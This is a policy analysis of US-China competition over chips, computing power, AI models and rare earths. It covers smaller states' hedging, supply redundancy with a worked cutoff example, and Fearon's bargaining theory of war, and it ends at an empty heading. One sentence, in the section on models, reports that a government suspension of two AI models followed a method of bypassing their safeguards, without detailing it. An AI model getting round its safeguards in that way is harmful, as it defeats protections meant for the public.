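# Plan B for Great-Power Technology Competition: Hedging by Smaller States, Redundant Chip Supply and AI Crisis Rules

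## What is being contested, and what would a Plan B be?

The United States and China are rivals in the technologies and materials behind artificial intelligence (AI): the most advanced computer chips, the data centres that house them, the AI models trained there, and the minerals used in the hardware. Both governments treat the contest as a matter of national security as well as trade. Each has limited what the other can buy, and three meetings between their leaders in 2026 have not produced a comprehensive settlement.

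A Plan B measure is a fallback that limits damage or danger while the rivalry continues. Smaller states can hedge by keeping useful ties with both rivals and leaving their own alignment unclear, as insurance against either outcome. Governments and firms can build redundancy, so that a second source, site or stock can meet a need if the first fails. The two powers can also agree in advance on crisis rules, which are procedures for handling AI emergencies and sharing some safety data.

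### Chips, computing power, models and minerals

Leading-edge chips are made with the most advanced manufacturing process in volume production, and AI developers need them in bulk. Training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 graphics processors, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, and some experts expect the number to reach millions by 2030. CSIS therefore regards US export controls on chips (legal limits on selling a product or technology to foreign buyers) as controls on AI. The military link is less direct. The latest US stealth fighter still uses chips of a type twenty years old, while a new phone may contain far more advanced ones, according to *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025). Yet the US and Chinese governments both regard chips as essential to military power, and US officials said in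 October 2022 that they wanted to deny China the chips behind its military modernisation and its surveillance systems.

The American lead is widest in computing power. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall largely to memory, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need. Huawei's designs also depend on older manufacturing processes.

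The gap in models is much narrower. On Epoch AI's index, the most capable model at any time since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which trailed only the two newest American models on one ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, while the German broadcaster DW put the lag at a few months. CAISI compared publicly released models. Unreleased models are harder for outsiders, including the rival government, to judge.

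In minerals, the dependence is reversed. China has roughly 60 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining, more than 90 per cent of refining and close to 90 per cent of finished permanent magnets, according to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on US exposure. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which let magnets work at high temperatures in fighter jets, electric cars and data-centre equipment. *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that a little over 5 per cent of the equipment and materials going to US chipmakers comes from China, but that China has some 90 per cent of the rare earths that chips require. The 5 per cent figure understates the risk, because a factory can stop if it lacks one cheap ingredient. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that one government can cut it off.

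Each side has reason to fear the other's chokepoints. In 2025 Beijing answered US tariffs by sharply cutting exports of critical minerals, and in May 2026 the White House listed Chinese promises on mineral supply among the gains from a summit. Washington had to bargain for materials it used to simply buy. Chinese leaders see American controls as an attempt to contain their country's growth, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supply as the United States. They are wary even of the chips Washington will sell. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists from May 2026, Lizzi C. Lee described how Beijing deliberately slowed purchases of Nvidia's H200 while officials argued over whether the chips would deepen dependence. That worry has a basis, since Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*,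 a December 2026 analysis of US policy, describes an American camp that favours selling chips to China because a dependent China would give Washington leverage.

### Two first choices and a fallback

For both powers, a Plan B is a fallback, and one first choice is to win. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI and offers a roadmap for winning it. China's corresponding goal is technological self-sufficiency. It is less clear what winning would mean. Some in Washington expect recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, to give whoever achieves it first a lead that nobody can close. Others expect its effects to be gradual.

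Rhodium Group projects that strict enforcement of US controls would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from six times China's total to 12 times. By 2030 the ratio could be 17 if China's chip production disappoints, or only five if it goes well. Under a looser policy of selling China supervised access to US computing power, the ratio would peak at seven and fall to five or three. These are scenarios, and Chinese manufacturing is the main uncertainty, but China remains in the competition in all of them.

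The other first choice is a comprehensive agreement on chips, minerals and the limits of AI development. Trump and Xi still had large disputes over AI chips and export controls when they met in November, Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Their trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027, and they did not extend it at the meeting (Chris Miller, *The chip war’s next battleground*, The Straits Times, 2026).

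A Plan B measure must be worth having if neither first choice succeeds, and it must work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Hedging and redundancy easily qualify because a state can do either without its rival's consent. Crisis rules require both sides to agree, but each can follow them out of self-interest. "Plan B" is a label for grouping the three, not the name of an established field. Scholars of smaller states study hedging, economists and industry analysts study supply chains, and arms control scholars study hotlines, mostly without reference to one another. The label also does not imply a particular motive. A government may build a chip plant at home to protect itself from a cutoff or to get ahead, and a rival cannot tell which from the plant alone.

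### Economic, diplomatic and military escalation

Escalation is an increase in the severity of a dispute. It can be economic (new tariffs, export controls and mineral bans), diplomatic (broken-off talks and expelled envoys) or military (from alerts and mobilisation to open fighting), and one kind can occur without the others.

In November 2026, two of them diverged within days, with technology controls pointing to worsening relations and diplomatic protocol to a thaw. Shortly before President Trump left for Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group calls this the department's biggest technology control of Trump's second term. Xi Jinping nevertheless met Trump at the airport, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

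Whether a measure reduces escalation depends on which kind is meant, since it may lower one kind and raise another. Feifei Hung, in the DigiChina forum, thought Taiwan had good reason to rely less on Washington's guarantees, but warned that any move that looked like hedging against Washington could itself cause friction. Taiwan would then be in a safer position but also in a diplomatic dispute. Similarly, a new rare-earth refinery outside China would reduce the effect of a Chinese mineral ban, but it might also leave Washington freer to tighten its chip controls because it would have less to fear from Chinese retaliation.

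### Why rivals fight when fighting is costly

To say how a measure could prevent a war, we need an account of why wars happen. The standard one comes from the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He starts with the puzzle of why states fight at all, since war destroys things the two sides could have kept, and so there ought to be a deal that both would prefer.

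Suppose two people have $100 to divide, and either can force a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. The fight is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, let p be state A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. Every division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is better for both than war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so it grows as the costs of war rise.

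One reason states miss this bargain is private information, which is what leaders know about their own strength and resolve that others do not. If both people in the example are sure they would win, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Sharing what they know would correct their optimism, but each gains by bluffing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect because German leaders had already dismissed such talk as bluster. Fearon shows that in his model an announcement with no consequences for the state making it does not change the risk of war, since a state with no intention of fighting would announce the same thing. Acts that a bluffing state would be less willing to take carry more information. He lists building weapons,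 mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad, and staking a leader's domestic standing on a promise. Some of these acts bring war closer even as they demonstrate resolve.

The other reason is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal but one of them will have an incentive to break it later. This can happen when striking first brings a large military advantage, which narrows the range of deals that would hold, or when power is shifting. Suppose two states divide a prize every year, and each values next year's prize at nine tenths of this year's, so that all the prizes together are worth ten of this year's. The rising state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today and an 80 per cent chance from next year. Fighting would lose the declining state the equivalent of one prize, whether or not it won. If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1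 = 4 prizes. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole of this year's prize, and from next year the rival will be strong enough to take nine tenths annually. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9 prizes. The declining state attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even though neither side has misjudged the other.

An essay titled *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both mechanisms to AI. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show which algorithms run inside it, so countries have plenty of private information. The author thinks the commitment problem is worse. If the first country to build an AI far beyond human ability gained a decisive advantage, nothing could hold it to its earlier promises, and a rival might prefer to attack early. The author's personal judgement is that the chance of such an advantage is above 50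 per cent. The problem has the same structure as the shifting-power example, except that the decline might take only a few months instead of years.

Fearon also considered prizes that cannot be divided, but thought them a weaker explanation for war; Powell (2006) argued that these cases are commitment problems too. A more serious limitation is that Fearon treats each state as a single rational decision-maker, setting aside irrational leaders and leaders who leave others to suffer the harm of war. The model therefore leaves out domestic politics and commercial interests, which, according to Bradford and colleagues, restrain both governments in the contest over chips. The model is also about war and extends to trade disputes only by analogy. A cutoff hurts both seller and buyer, but a government can reverse an export ban, unlike an invasion.

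### What each measure could change

Hedging changes who sides with whom, and so alters p, the odds. It also alters what the rivals know about those odds. Fearon counts the intentions of third states among the private information that leads to miscalculation. *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, a study of how military disputes begin, argues that alliances matter because they show a challenger who is likely to intervene. A state that leaves its alignment unclear withholds that information. The resulting doubt might make a challenger cautious, or it might let both rivals assume the same country is on their side.

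A buyer with a second supplier loses less in a cutoff, so a supplier can extract less by threatening one. Redundancy's effect on the risk of war is less clear, because lower costs of war narrow the bargaining range, and much depends on whose costs fall. In Fearon's model, a challenger who knows the other side's position can raise its demands to p + b, the point at which the defender would rather fight. Spare capacity on the defender's side lowers its cost of war, b, and so reduces what the challenger can take. Spare capacity on the challenger's side lowers its own cost, a, which makes a gamble on war more tempting. Policy has already moved towards redundancy. Seth (2026), in *Can the US and its allies break China’s grip on rare earths*, reported a senior US official's call for a strategy covering the whole supply chain.

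Crisis rules change what each government knows during a crisis. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) find some indication that crises are most prone to escalate early, when neither party is clear about the other's red lines. But a message over a hotline, a standing direct link between two governments, is cheap talk in Fearon's sense, so the receiver has reason to doubt it when their interests conflict. Crisis rules are more promising for AI incidents that nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or a theft, because both governments want the truth known. Even then, a state that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so the rules need to provide evidence the other side can check.

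None of the three does much about the commitment problem. Neither a hotline nor a second refinery stops a lead from growing. Fearon suggested that a rising state might give up some of the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked, but that would take the kind of bargain the two powers have failed to reach. If the main danger is a sudden and permanent AI lead, Plan B measures address it only marginally.

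### What would count as evidence

If a government installs a hotline with a rival and no war follows, that proves little about the hotline, because most pairs of states are at peace in most years anyway. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know what the same rivals would have done in the same years without it, which nobody can observe. They usually use other states or other periods for comparison instead, and the results are only reliable if those cases closely resemble the original.

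States that adopt these measures often differ from those that don't, because governments choose them for reasons. A hotline will look more effective than it is if two states set it up because they had already decided to avoid war, and less effective than it is if they set it up because they had just had a bad scare and expected more. Countries that hedge successfully may be those that neither power was pressing very hard. Firms tend to look for a second supplier after the first has failed them, so redundancy and supply trouble appear together in the data even where redundancy helps. These distortions, which arise because the cases observed differ systematically from the rest, are called selection effects.

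Selection effects can reverse a finding. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) re-examines a dispute about how often threats issued during a crisis protect a third country from attack. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same list, accepted only ten as genuine cases, and found at most two successes. The two teams agreed on the definition of success and blamed each other's coding. Fearon explains the difference by noting that challengers choose which crises to start. A state that expects firm resistance usually does not start one, and those that do so anyway are unusually determined. The most credible threats should therefore fail most often among recorded crises, even if the same credibility has prevented many other crises. Lebow and Stein had discarded cases in which the threats did not look credible,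 which left them with the cases in which threats were most likely to fail.

Judging crisis rules by famous crises leads to the same mistake. If a hotline settled nine alarms out of ten before they became news, historians would be left with only the tenth. Better evidence would come from cases in which states acquired a measure for reasons unrelated to the danger they faced, or from experiments in which researchers decide who gets it. Archives can also help when they show that an official received a message, believed it, and called off an action already under way.

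## How do smaller states hedge between rival technology suppliers?

### What counts as hedging

Many political scientists place hedging between balancing, which means siding against a strong power, and bandwagoning, which means siding with it. They disagree about what a state has to do to count as hedging. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) surveyed the definitions and found that some scholars use the word for a posture towards the great powers, some for a mix of economic engagement and fallback security arrangements, and others for precautions that have little to do with alignment, such as insuring against an energy shortage.

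Evelyn Goh's 2005 definition of hedging is among the most widely used. Her restatement in The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* is that states hedge when they cannot settle on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality. They "cultivate a middle position" to avoid choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other. Cheng-Chwee Kuik puts more weight on insurance. A government that is unsure how the contest will end keeps its fallback options open. *Light or Heavy Hedging* (2020) describes how, in practice, the hedger pursues profitable cooperation with a rising power while taking precautions against it. The two sets of policies offset each other, and the state appears to side with nobody.

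Lim and Cooper set a stricter test in *Reassessing hedging*. They exclude any activity that does not force a state into a trade-off over its security, and limit the term "hedging" to signals that create doubt about how far the state shares security interests with each great power. For Southeast Asia, Goh concluded that a treaty ally of one power cannot really be hedging between the two. That excludes the Philippines and Thailand, both US allies, however much they trade with China. In her view, the clearest hedgers in the mid-2000s were Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore.

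Whether Singapore hedged in June 2020 depends on the definition. It signed eight memorandums with Shenzhen on a joint "smart city" initiative, which The Diplomat's *Singapore Decides on 5G Networks* (2020) presented as a way for companies in both countries to profit from the digital economy. Under Kuik's definition, the memorandums are the profitable half of a hedge. They do not count as hedging under Lim and Cooper's, because Singapore did not have to give up any security cooperation with Washington to sign them.

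Rival powers can also come to treat a purchasing decision as a sign of alignment even when the policy behind it hasn't changed. Darren Lim later described such a case in Asia Times. When Australia excluded Huawei from its 5G mobile network in 2018, it said the decision was only about network security, but Beijing took it as hostility and President Trump praised it. If a government now buys Huawei equipment because it is cheap, Washington may treat the purchase as a statement about alignment. Whether a state is hedging in technology therefore depends partly on how the two rivals interpret what it buys.

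### Telecom networks

5G is the best-documented case because most governments in Southeast Asia had to make the same choice within a few years of each other. A comparative study of selected states in the region found that all of them hedged, but that Vietnam and, to some extent, Singapore hedged more heavily than Indonesia and Malaysia. To protect themselves, Vietnam and Singapore gave up a cheap supplier by keeping Chinese companies out of their main 5G networks, though they continued to cooperate with China in other fields. Their neighbours mostly did not take this precaution.

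Vietnam chose to develop its own 5G technology, according to The Strategist's *What's next for 5G in Southeast Asia?*, which also found that Chinese suppliers were still active across the region in 4G, cloud computing and smart cities. Singapore only partly excluded Chinese suppliers. Its two nationwide networks went to Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, but TPG, a smaller operator, chose Huawei for its localised network (Jayakumar and Harjani, 2020, *5G and Techno-Nationalism*).

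The study attributes the differences to domestic politics. Ruling elites justify their hold on power in different ways, some by growth and some by protecting the nation, which affects how they weigh cheap equipment against security risks. This is plausible, but the countries differ in many other ways too. Vietnam, for instance, has a maritime dispute with China that produced a serious stand-off in 2014. A handful of cases cannot separate the two explanations. Goh, writing in 2016, called Vietnam a relatively weak hedger because it had only limited security ties with the United States to set against its ties with China. "Weak" here refers to a state's limited options, which it may have even if it takes heavy precautions.

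Vietnam's position has since changed. A consortium including Huawei won a $23 million contract for 5G equipment in April 2025, weeks after the White House announced tariffs on Vietnamese goods. ZTE, another Chinese firm, won at least two antenna contracts worth over $20 million in total. Reuters could not establish whether the contracts were linked to the tariffs (*Huawei, ZTE seal 5G deals in Vietnam after US tariffs*, 2025). By March 2026 a third operator, the police-owned Mobifone, was in talks with Chinese firms despite US warnings, Guarascio and Nguyen reported. Ericsson and Nokia still have the contracts for the core, the central part of a network that manages subscribers and routes their traffic. Vietnam now hedges within a single network, using European equipment in the core and some Chinese equipment at the edge.

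When a country is already buying antennas, adding a second supplier brings little extra expense beyond the work of making the two makes of equipment function together. Replacing a supplier later is much slower, because crews would have to visit every site, which would take years for a national network. Installed antennas keep working if the manufacturer stops selling, so a cutoff does its damage gradually, through missing spare parts and software updates. A second operator with different equipment could take over sooner, but only for as many customers as its network can carry, and TPG's network in Singapore could not have carried the whole country.

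### Chips and data centres

Smaller states have much less room to hedge on chips. No country is close to self-sufficiency in making them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make the most advanced ones (Marijan, Pullen and colleagues, 2024, *When the chips are down*). Nearly every smaller state is unable to duplicate that manufacturing, but it can still choose between finished products. Malaysia has said openly that it wants both American and Chinese chips. Its former trade and industry minister described the country's neutrality as including access to chips from Nvidia and from Huawei (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*).

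Huawei's chips currently offer little protection against losing access to Nvidia's. Huawei produces far fewer chips than Nvidia, and a Malaysian buyer would have to compete for them with buyers across China. Engineers would also need to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, so switching would probably take many months even if Huawei's chips were available. But a ban on sales would not disable the chips a country already has. It would halt expansion first and affect existing services only as the hardware wore out or became outdated.

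Malaysia handles 13 per cent of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, the stages after the circuits have been made, which gives both rivals a reason to stay on good terms with it. Electrical and electronic goods make up 44.3 per cent of its exports, so it has a great deal to lose if either stops buying. Malaysia has also kept the option of using Chinese telecoms suppliers. The operator U Mobile signed memorandums with both Huawei and ZTE for its 5G network, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Malaysia's U Mobile signs MoU's with Huawei and ZTE* (2025). A shortage of engineers limits the country more than access to suppliers does. Wong and colleagues estimate that it needs 50,000 engineers but produces 5,000 engineering graduates a year, so filling the gap would take ten years even if none of them emigrated.

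Indonesia is approaching the problem by supplying the land and electricity for a campus on Batam, an island near Singapore. From the first quarter of 2027, the campus will run 170,000 Nvidia accelerators (chips specialised for AI) and use 360 megawatts of power in total, including cooling. Firmus Technologies, an Australian firm, is developing the campus with Singapore-based DayOne and will operate it.

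This may not count as a hedge. Three countries besides the United States have a stake in the campus, which makes it awkward for any one of them to close it. But all the accelerators are American, and Washington decides who may buy more. It also restricts who may use them, with a November rule against renting such computing power to Chinese developers abroad. Indonesia has no right to use the computers in an emergency just because the buildings are on its soil, unless a contract or a law reserves some of them. A government that wanted that insurance would have to negotiate it before construction, because it would be too late to build a 360-megawatt campus after a cutoff. It would also need reliable electricity, and Indonesia had blackouts in mid-2026.

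### Cloud services

Some Southeast Asian countries already have both American and Chinese cloud providers, which rent out computing and storage in their own data centres. The Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud has run data centres in Malaysia since 2017 and in Indonesia since 2018, having started when American providers served the region mainly from Singapore, according to the Lowy Institute. Large companies from the United States and China now have a significant presence in Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution noted in Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition*.

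A country with two cloud providers may still be unable to switch quickly between them. If a ministry keeps an up-to-date copy of its systems running on the second cloud, it can switch within hours, but it pays for much of its storage and computing twice and needs staff who know both systems. If it keeps only a copy of the data, engineers have to rebuild the applications, which can take months because many will rely on tools that only the first provider offers. The cheapest arrangement, a framework contract with the second provider and nothing stored there, gives little protection in the first weeks after a cutoff.

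Hass also points out that the US government plans to export its "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards. A country that buys these as a package doesn't have to integrate them itself, but it may find it much harder to replace just one later.

### Models

Until the summer of 2026, losing access to a foreign AI model was a hypothetical danger. On 12 June, the US government directed the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available. The directive was a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the models,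 according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department later authorised release to certain trusted partners and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Access returned the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

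Anthropic understood the directive as a response to a method of bypassing the model's safeguards. The directive did not target any particular state, hedging or otherwise, and allies lost access along with everyone else. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their software. A country can therefore be cut off without a dispute with its supplier, and close alignment with Washington would not have helped.

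Governments could respond in several ways, which protect against different risks. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI. That would protect Japan against trouble with one company, but not against a US government order covering the whole industry. South Korea was already sponsoring a national competition to build Korean-language models. One analyst Gordon interviewed expected ambitious economies in the Middle East to try to build their own models, which is the slowest and most expensive option.

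The cheap way to hedge is to download a model. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, which are the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, and neither the developer nor a government can switch it off remotely. In June, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, about one fourteenth of the $50 charged for Fable 5. The stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October by Moonshot AI, costs $10, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. However, these prices are for using the developers' own servers, and a government that relies only on those servers has added a Chinese provider that could also cut it off. To protect itself, it needs a copy of the weights and computers to run them on.

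Running Kimi K3.1 Pro takes a lot of hardware. The model has 3 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.5 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least 11 of them, and serving many users at once takes more. A ministry could afford that, but it would still be running a Chinese model on American chips, which protects it from losing access to a model but leaves it dependent on Washington for the next generation of hardware. The model could take over simple tasks within days if the machines and staff were ready, but otherwise the country would have to wait for chips during the emergency.

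The other drawback is lower quality. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Amazon's Ergo, an American model that anyone can download, was 177 days behind. A country that would rather not rely on Chinese software can therefore get much the same protection if it accepts about three more months of lag. Epoch AI finds that the best downloadable models have been four months behind on average since January. The real gap may be wider, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from the spring, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

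A lag of a few months matters little for translating forms or answering questions about pensions, but it could matter a great deal for finding software flaws before an attacker does. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some applications, but that no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to give the Trump administration second thoughts. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, every government that relied on them would keep its downloaded copy but fall further behind each month.

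### Data rules, standards and the "swing states"

Rules and standards determine how quickly a state can switch suppliers in the other layers. If the law requires a current copy of public records to be kept in the country, in a format other systems can read, a replacement provider can start from that copy. Such measures mainly require officials' time and compliance work. Common standards take years to agree, however, so states need to settle them well before a disruption. Lim suggests that Southeast Asian states, alone or through their regional association ASEAN, promote standards that let equipment from both technology systems work together.

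The United States and China are also recruiting members for their own groups. Washington launched Pax Silica, a group on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, in December 2025, and Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. By September, only two ASEAN members, Singapore and the Philippines, had joined the American group, and Washington was drafting a letter to press its partners to choose.

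Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that some states in this position can gain influence as well as protect themselves. She calls them technological swing states, meaning countries with real technical capacity and no exclusive commitment to either power. She starts from the fact that nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why a large AI model produces a given output. Governments therefore cannot establish that a model is safe by inspecting it, and rely instead on audits, certificates and disclosure rules. If the two rivals cannot check each other's systems, a third country that both find credible can gain influence by running or designing the checks.

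She illustrates this with three countries. South Korea delays and hedges. It is a US ally that makes over 60 per cent of the world's memory chips, but it sent more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024. When Washington restricted sales of chipmaking equipment, Seoul gained time by obtaining waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore aligns selectively, working with each power on particular tasks. It also publishes governance rules that other countries can adopt, beginning with an AI framework in 2019. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion from security towards development and inclusion.

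Tran combines case studies with process tracing, which means following a sequence of decisions to see whether the proposed cause was at work at each step. She uses terms from network theory but does not measure any networks. She acknowledges that she covers only three selected countries and does not claim that their governments consciously planned what they did. This selection may bias her findings, because all three countries are capable and relatively successful, and none tried the same thing and failed. The Korean case is also weaker than it first appears. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the waivers, which suggests that Seoul had received a favour and had limited power to insist on it. South Korea, as a treaty ally, also would not count as a hedger on Lim and Cooper's test.

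### How much would stop? A worked example

Public services that a country runs on its own servers may still depend on a foreign power's AI models. Suppose a country runs 70 per cent of its public services on that power's cloud and the rest on its own servers, and 40 per cent of the services in each group cannot work without the power's models. A cutoff of both the cloud and the models would stop the 70 per cent on the cloud and 40 per cent of the remaining 30, which adds 12 points, for a total of 82 per cent.

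If a share c of services depends on the foreign cloud and a share m on the foreign models, and the two are independent, the share that stops is 1 − (1 − c)(1 − m). If the government prepares local copies of half of its cloud services, c falls to 35 per cent. If it also installs a downloaded model that can do the work in three quarters of the services that need one, m falls to 10 per cent.

| Preparation | Depends on foreign cloud (c) | Depends on foreign models (m) | Share that stops |
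|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 82% |
| Local hosting only | 35% | 40% | 61% |
| Second model only | 70% | 10% | 73% |
| Both | 35% | 10% | 41.5% |

Local hosting alone saves 21 points and the second model alone saves nine. Together they save 40.5, more than the sum, because a service that needs both a server and a model survives only if it has a substitute for each. A government that adopts only one of these measures may gain less than it hoped. The formula weights all services equally, but a real ministry would give more weight to hospitals and payments than to museum tickets.

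The loss also depends on how quickly a country can switch over. In an 18-day cutoff, the length of the June directive, an unprepared country would lose the equivalent of 14.8 days of all its public services (18 × 0.82). A country that had made both preparations but needed four days to switch over would lose 9.1 days (4 × 0.82 + 14 × 0.415). If the switch took three weeks, the preparations would make no difference.

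The government might instead move half of its cloud services to the other great power. Leaving the models aside, a cutoff by either power would then stop 35 per cent of services instead of 70. But two governments could now impose a cutoff. If each is as likely to do so as the original supplier was, the average loss stays the same, because the country suffers half the damage twice as often. The move protects the country only against the worst case. To lower the average loss as well, it would have to pay twice so that the same services could run in either place.

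## Does hedging lower the risk of conflict between the great powers?

Hedging can protect a smaller state without making the great powers less likely to fight. In 1914 the Netherlands had useful ties with both Britain and Germany, and Dutch politicians did not answer when their own military asked which of the two it would have to fight. Both powers left the country alone, but they still went to war with each other after Germany invaded Belgium, which was also neutral. Researchers have mostly studied how well hedging serves the smaller state. Its effect on the rivals is harder to observe, and there are plausible arguments both that it lowers the risk of conflict and that it raises it.

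### How hedging could help keep the peace

If every state belongs to one of two tight alliances, a quarrel between any two members can draw in the rest. Sweijs (2010), in *The Role of Small Powers in the Outbreak of Great Power War*, cites a review of 634 military disputes in the twentieth century. About three quarters involved only two states, and these were among the least likely to escalate. Sweijs infers that disputes with more participants are more dangerous, but outsiders may also have joined because the disputes were already serious, and the numbers alone cannot settle which came first. A second argument against blocs is that an uncommitted small state can change partners without causing a crisis, because it is too small to upset the overall balance.

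Hedging may also reduce the fear of encirclement. A power whose neighbours join a rival's alliance one after another has reason to expect its position to keep getting worse. In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks early when it expects this. As long as Malaysia buys from both sides, neither China nor the United States has to conclude that it has lost Malaysia to the other.

Finally, a country on good terms with both rivals can bring them together. The historian Paul Schroeder, whom Sweijs quotes, wrote that small states linked the great powers of nineteenth-century Europe by "giving them something in common to manage". Persia did this for Britain and Russia in 1907, when they divided it into spheres of influence with a neutral zone in the middle, which they supervised together. The arrangement harmed Persia, which both powers exploited economically. Austria fared better, and one scholar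 credits its neutrality, agreed in 1955, with building trust that later helped Washington and Moscow negotiate limits on nuclear weapons. However, a go-between needs diplomatic relations with both sides, and it is not obvious that buying both sides' chips or antennas adds much to that.

### Abandonment and entrapment

In 1984 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described a dilemma that states face in alliances. They risk abandonment, in which an ally changes sides or fails to help when it matters, and entrapment, in which an ally drags them into a war over interests they do not share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A government that promises its patron full support is less likely to lose the patron but more likely to end up in the patron's wars. If it keeps its distance, it can stay out of those wars more easily, but it may have to face an attack alone.

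A hedging state accepts a higher risk of abandonment in return for a lower risk of entrapment. The great powers face a similar trade-off. A small country cannot easily drag Washington into a war if Washington never promised to defend it, but Washington also has less influence over such a country. Hwang (2025) points out in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises* that allies often discourage one another from unnecessary conflicts, but a hedger may have no patron close enough to restrain it.

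Snyder added that support for an ally also affects the rival. Firm support may deter the rival, or it may alarm the rival and make the ally reckless. Weak support may calm the rival or encourage it to push harder. Hedging has the same advantages and drawbacks as weak support, and which matter more depends on what the rival wants.

### How doubt can deter or mislead

A country that might join the defender deters an attack more than one that has promised to stay neutral, but less than a reliable ally. Suppose a challenger already holds $30 of a $100 prize, and a war for the rest would cost it $20. It thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning everything if a third country stays out, but only a 30 per cent chance if that country joins the defender. After the cost of the war, an attack is worth an average of $40 if the country stays out and $10 if it joins. If the challenger thinks the two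 are equally likely, an attack is worth $25, less than the $30 it already holds, so it doesn't attack. It would attack only if it put the chance of intervention below one third.

Conflict can break out when the rivals disagree about how likely the same country is to intervene. A challenger that puts the chance of intervention at 20 per cent values an attack at $34 and will fight unless it gets a better offer. A defender that puts the chance at 80 per cent calculates that the attack is worth only $16 to the challenger, assumes the threat is a bluff, and offers nothing.

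Doubtful commitments may nevertheless lead to confrontations more often than to wars. Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, modelled a challenger facing an alliance of uncertain reliability, and tested the model on military disputes that challengers started against members of defensive alliances. Signs of unreliability provoke disputes, but they also lead the alliance's members to make concessions instead of risking war. If hedgers' partial commitments work in the same way, rivals would test them often but usually stop short of fighting. This depends on the defender knowing that its support is doubtful, and the defender in the example does not know this.

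### Bidding for the undecided

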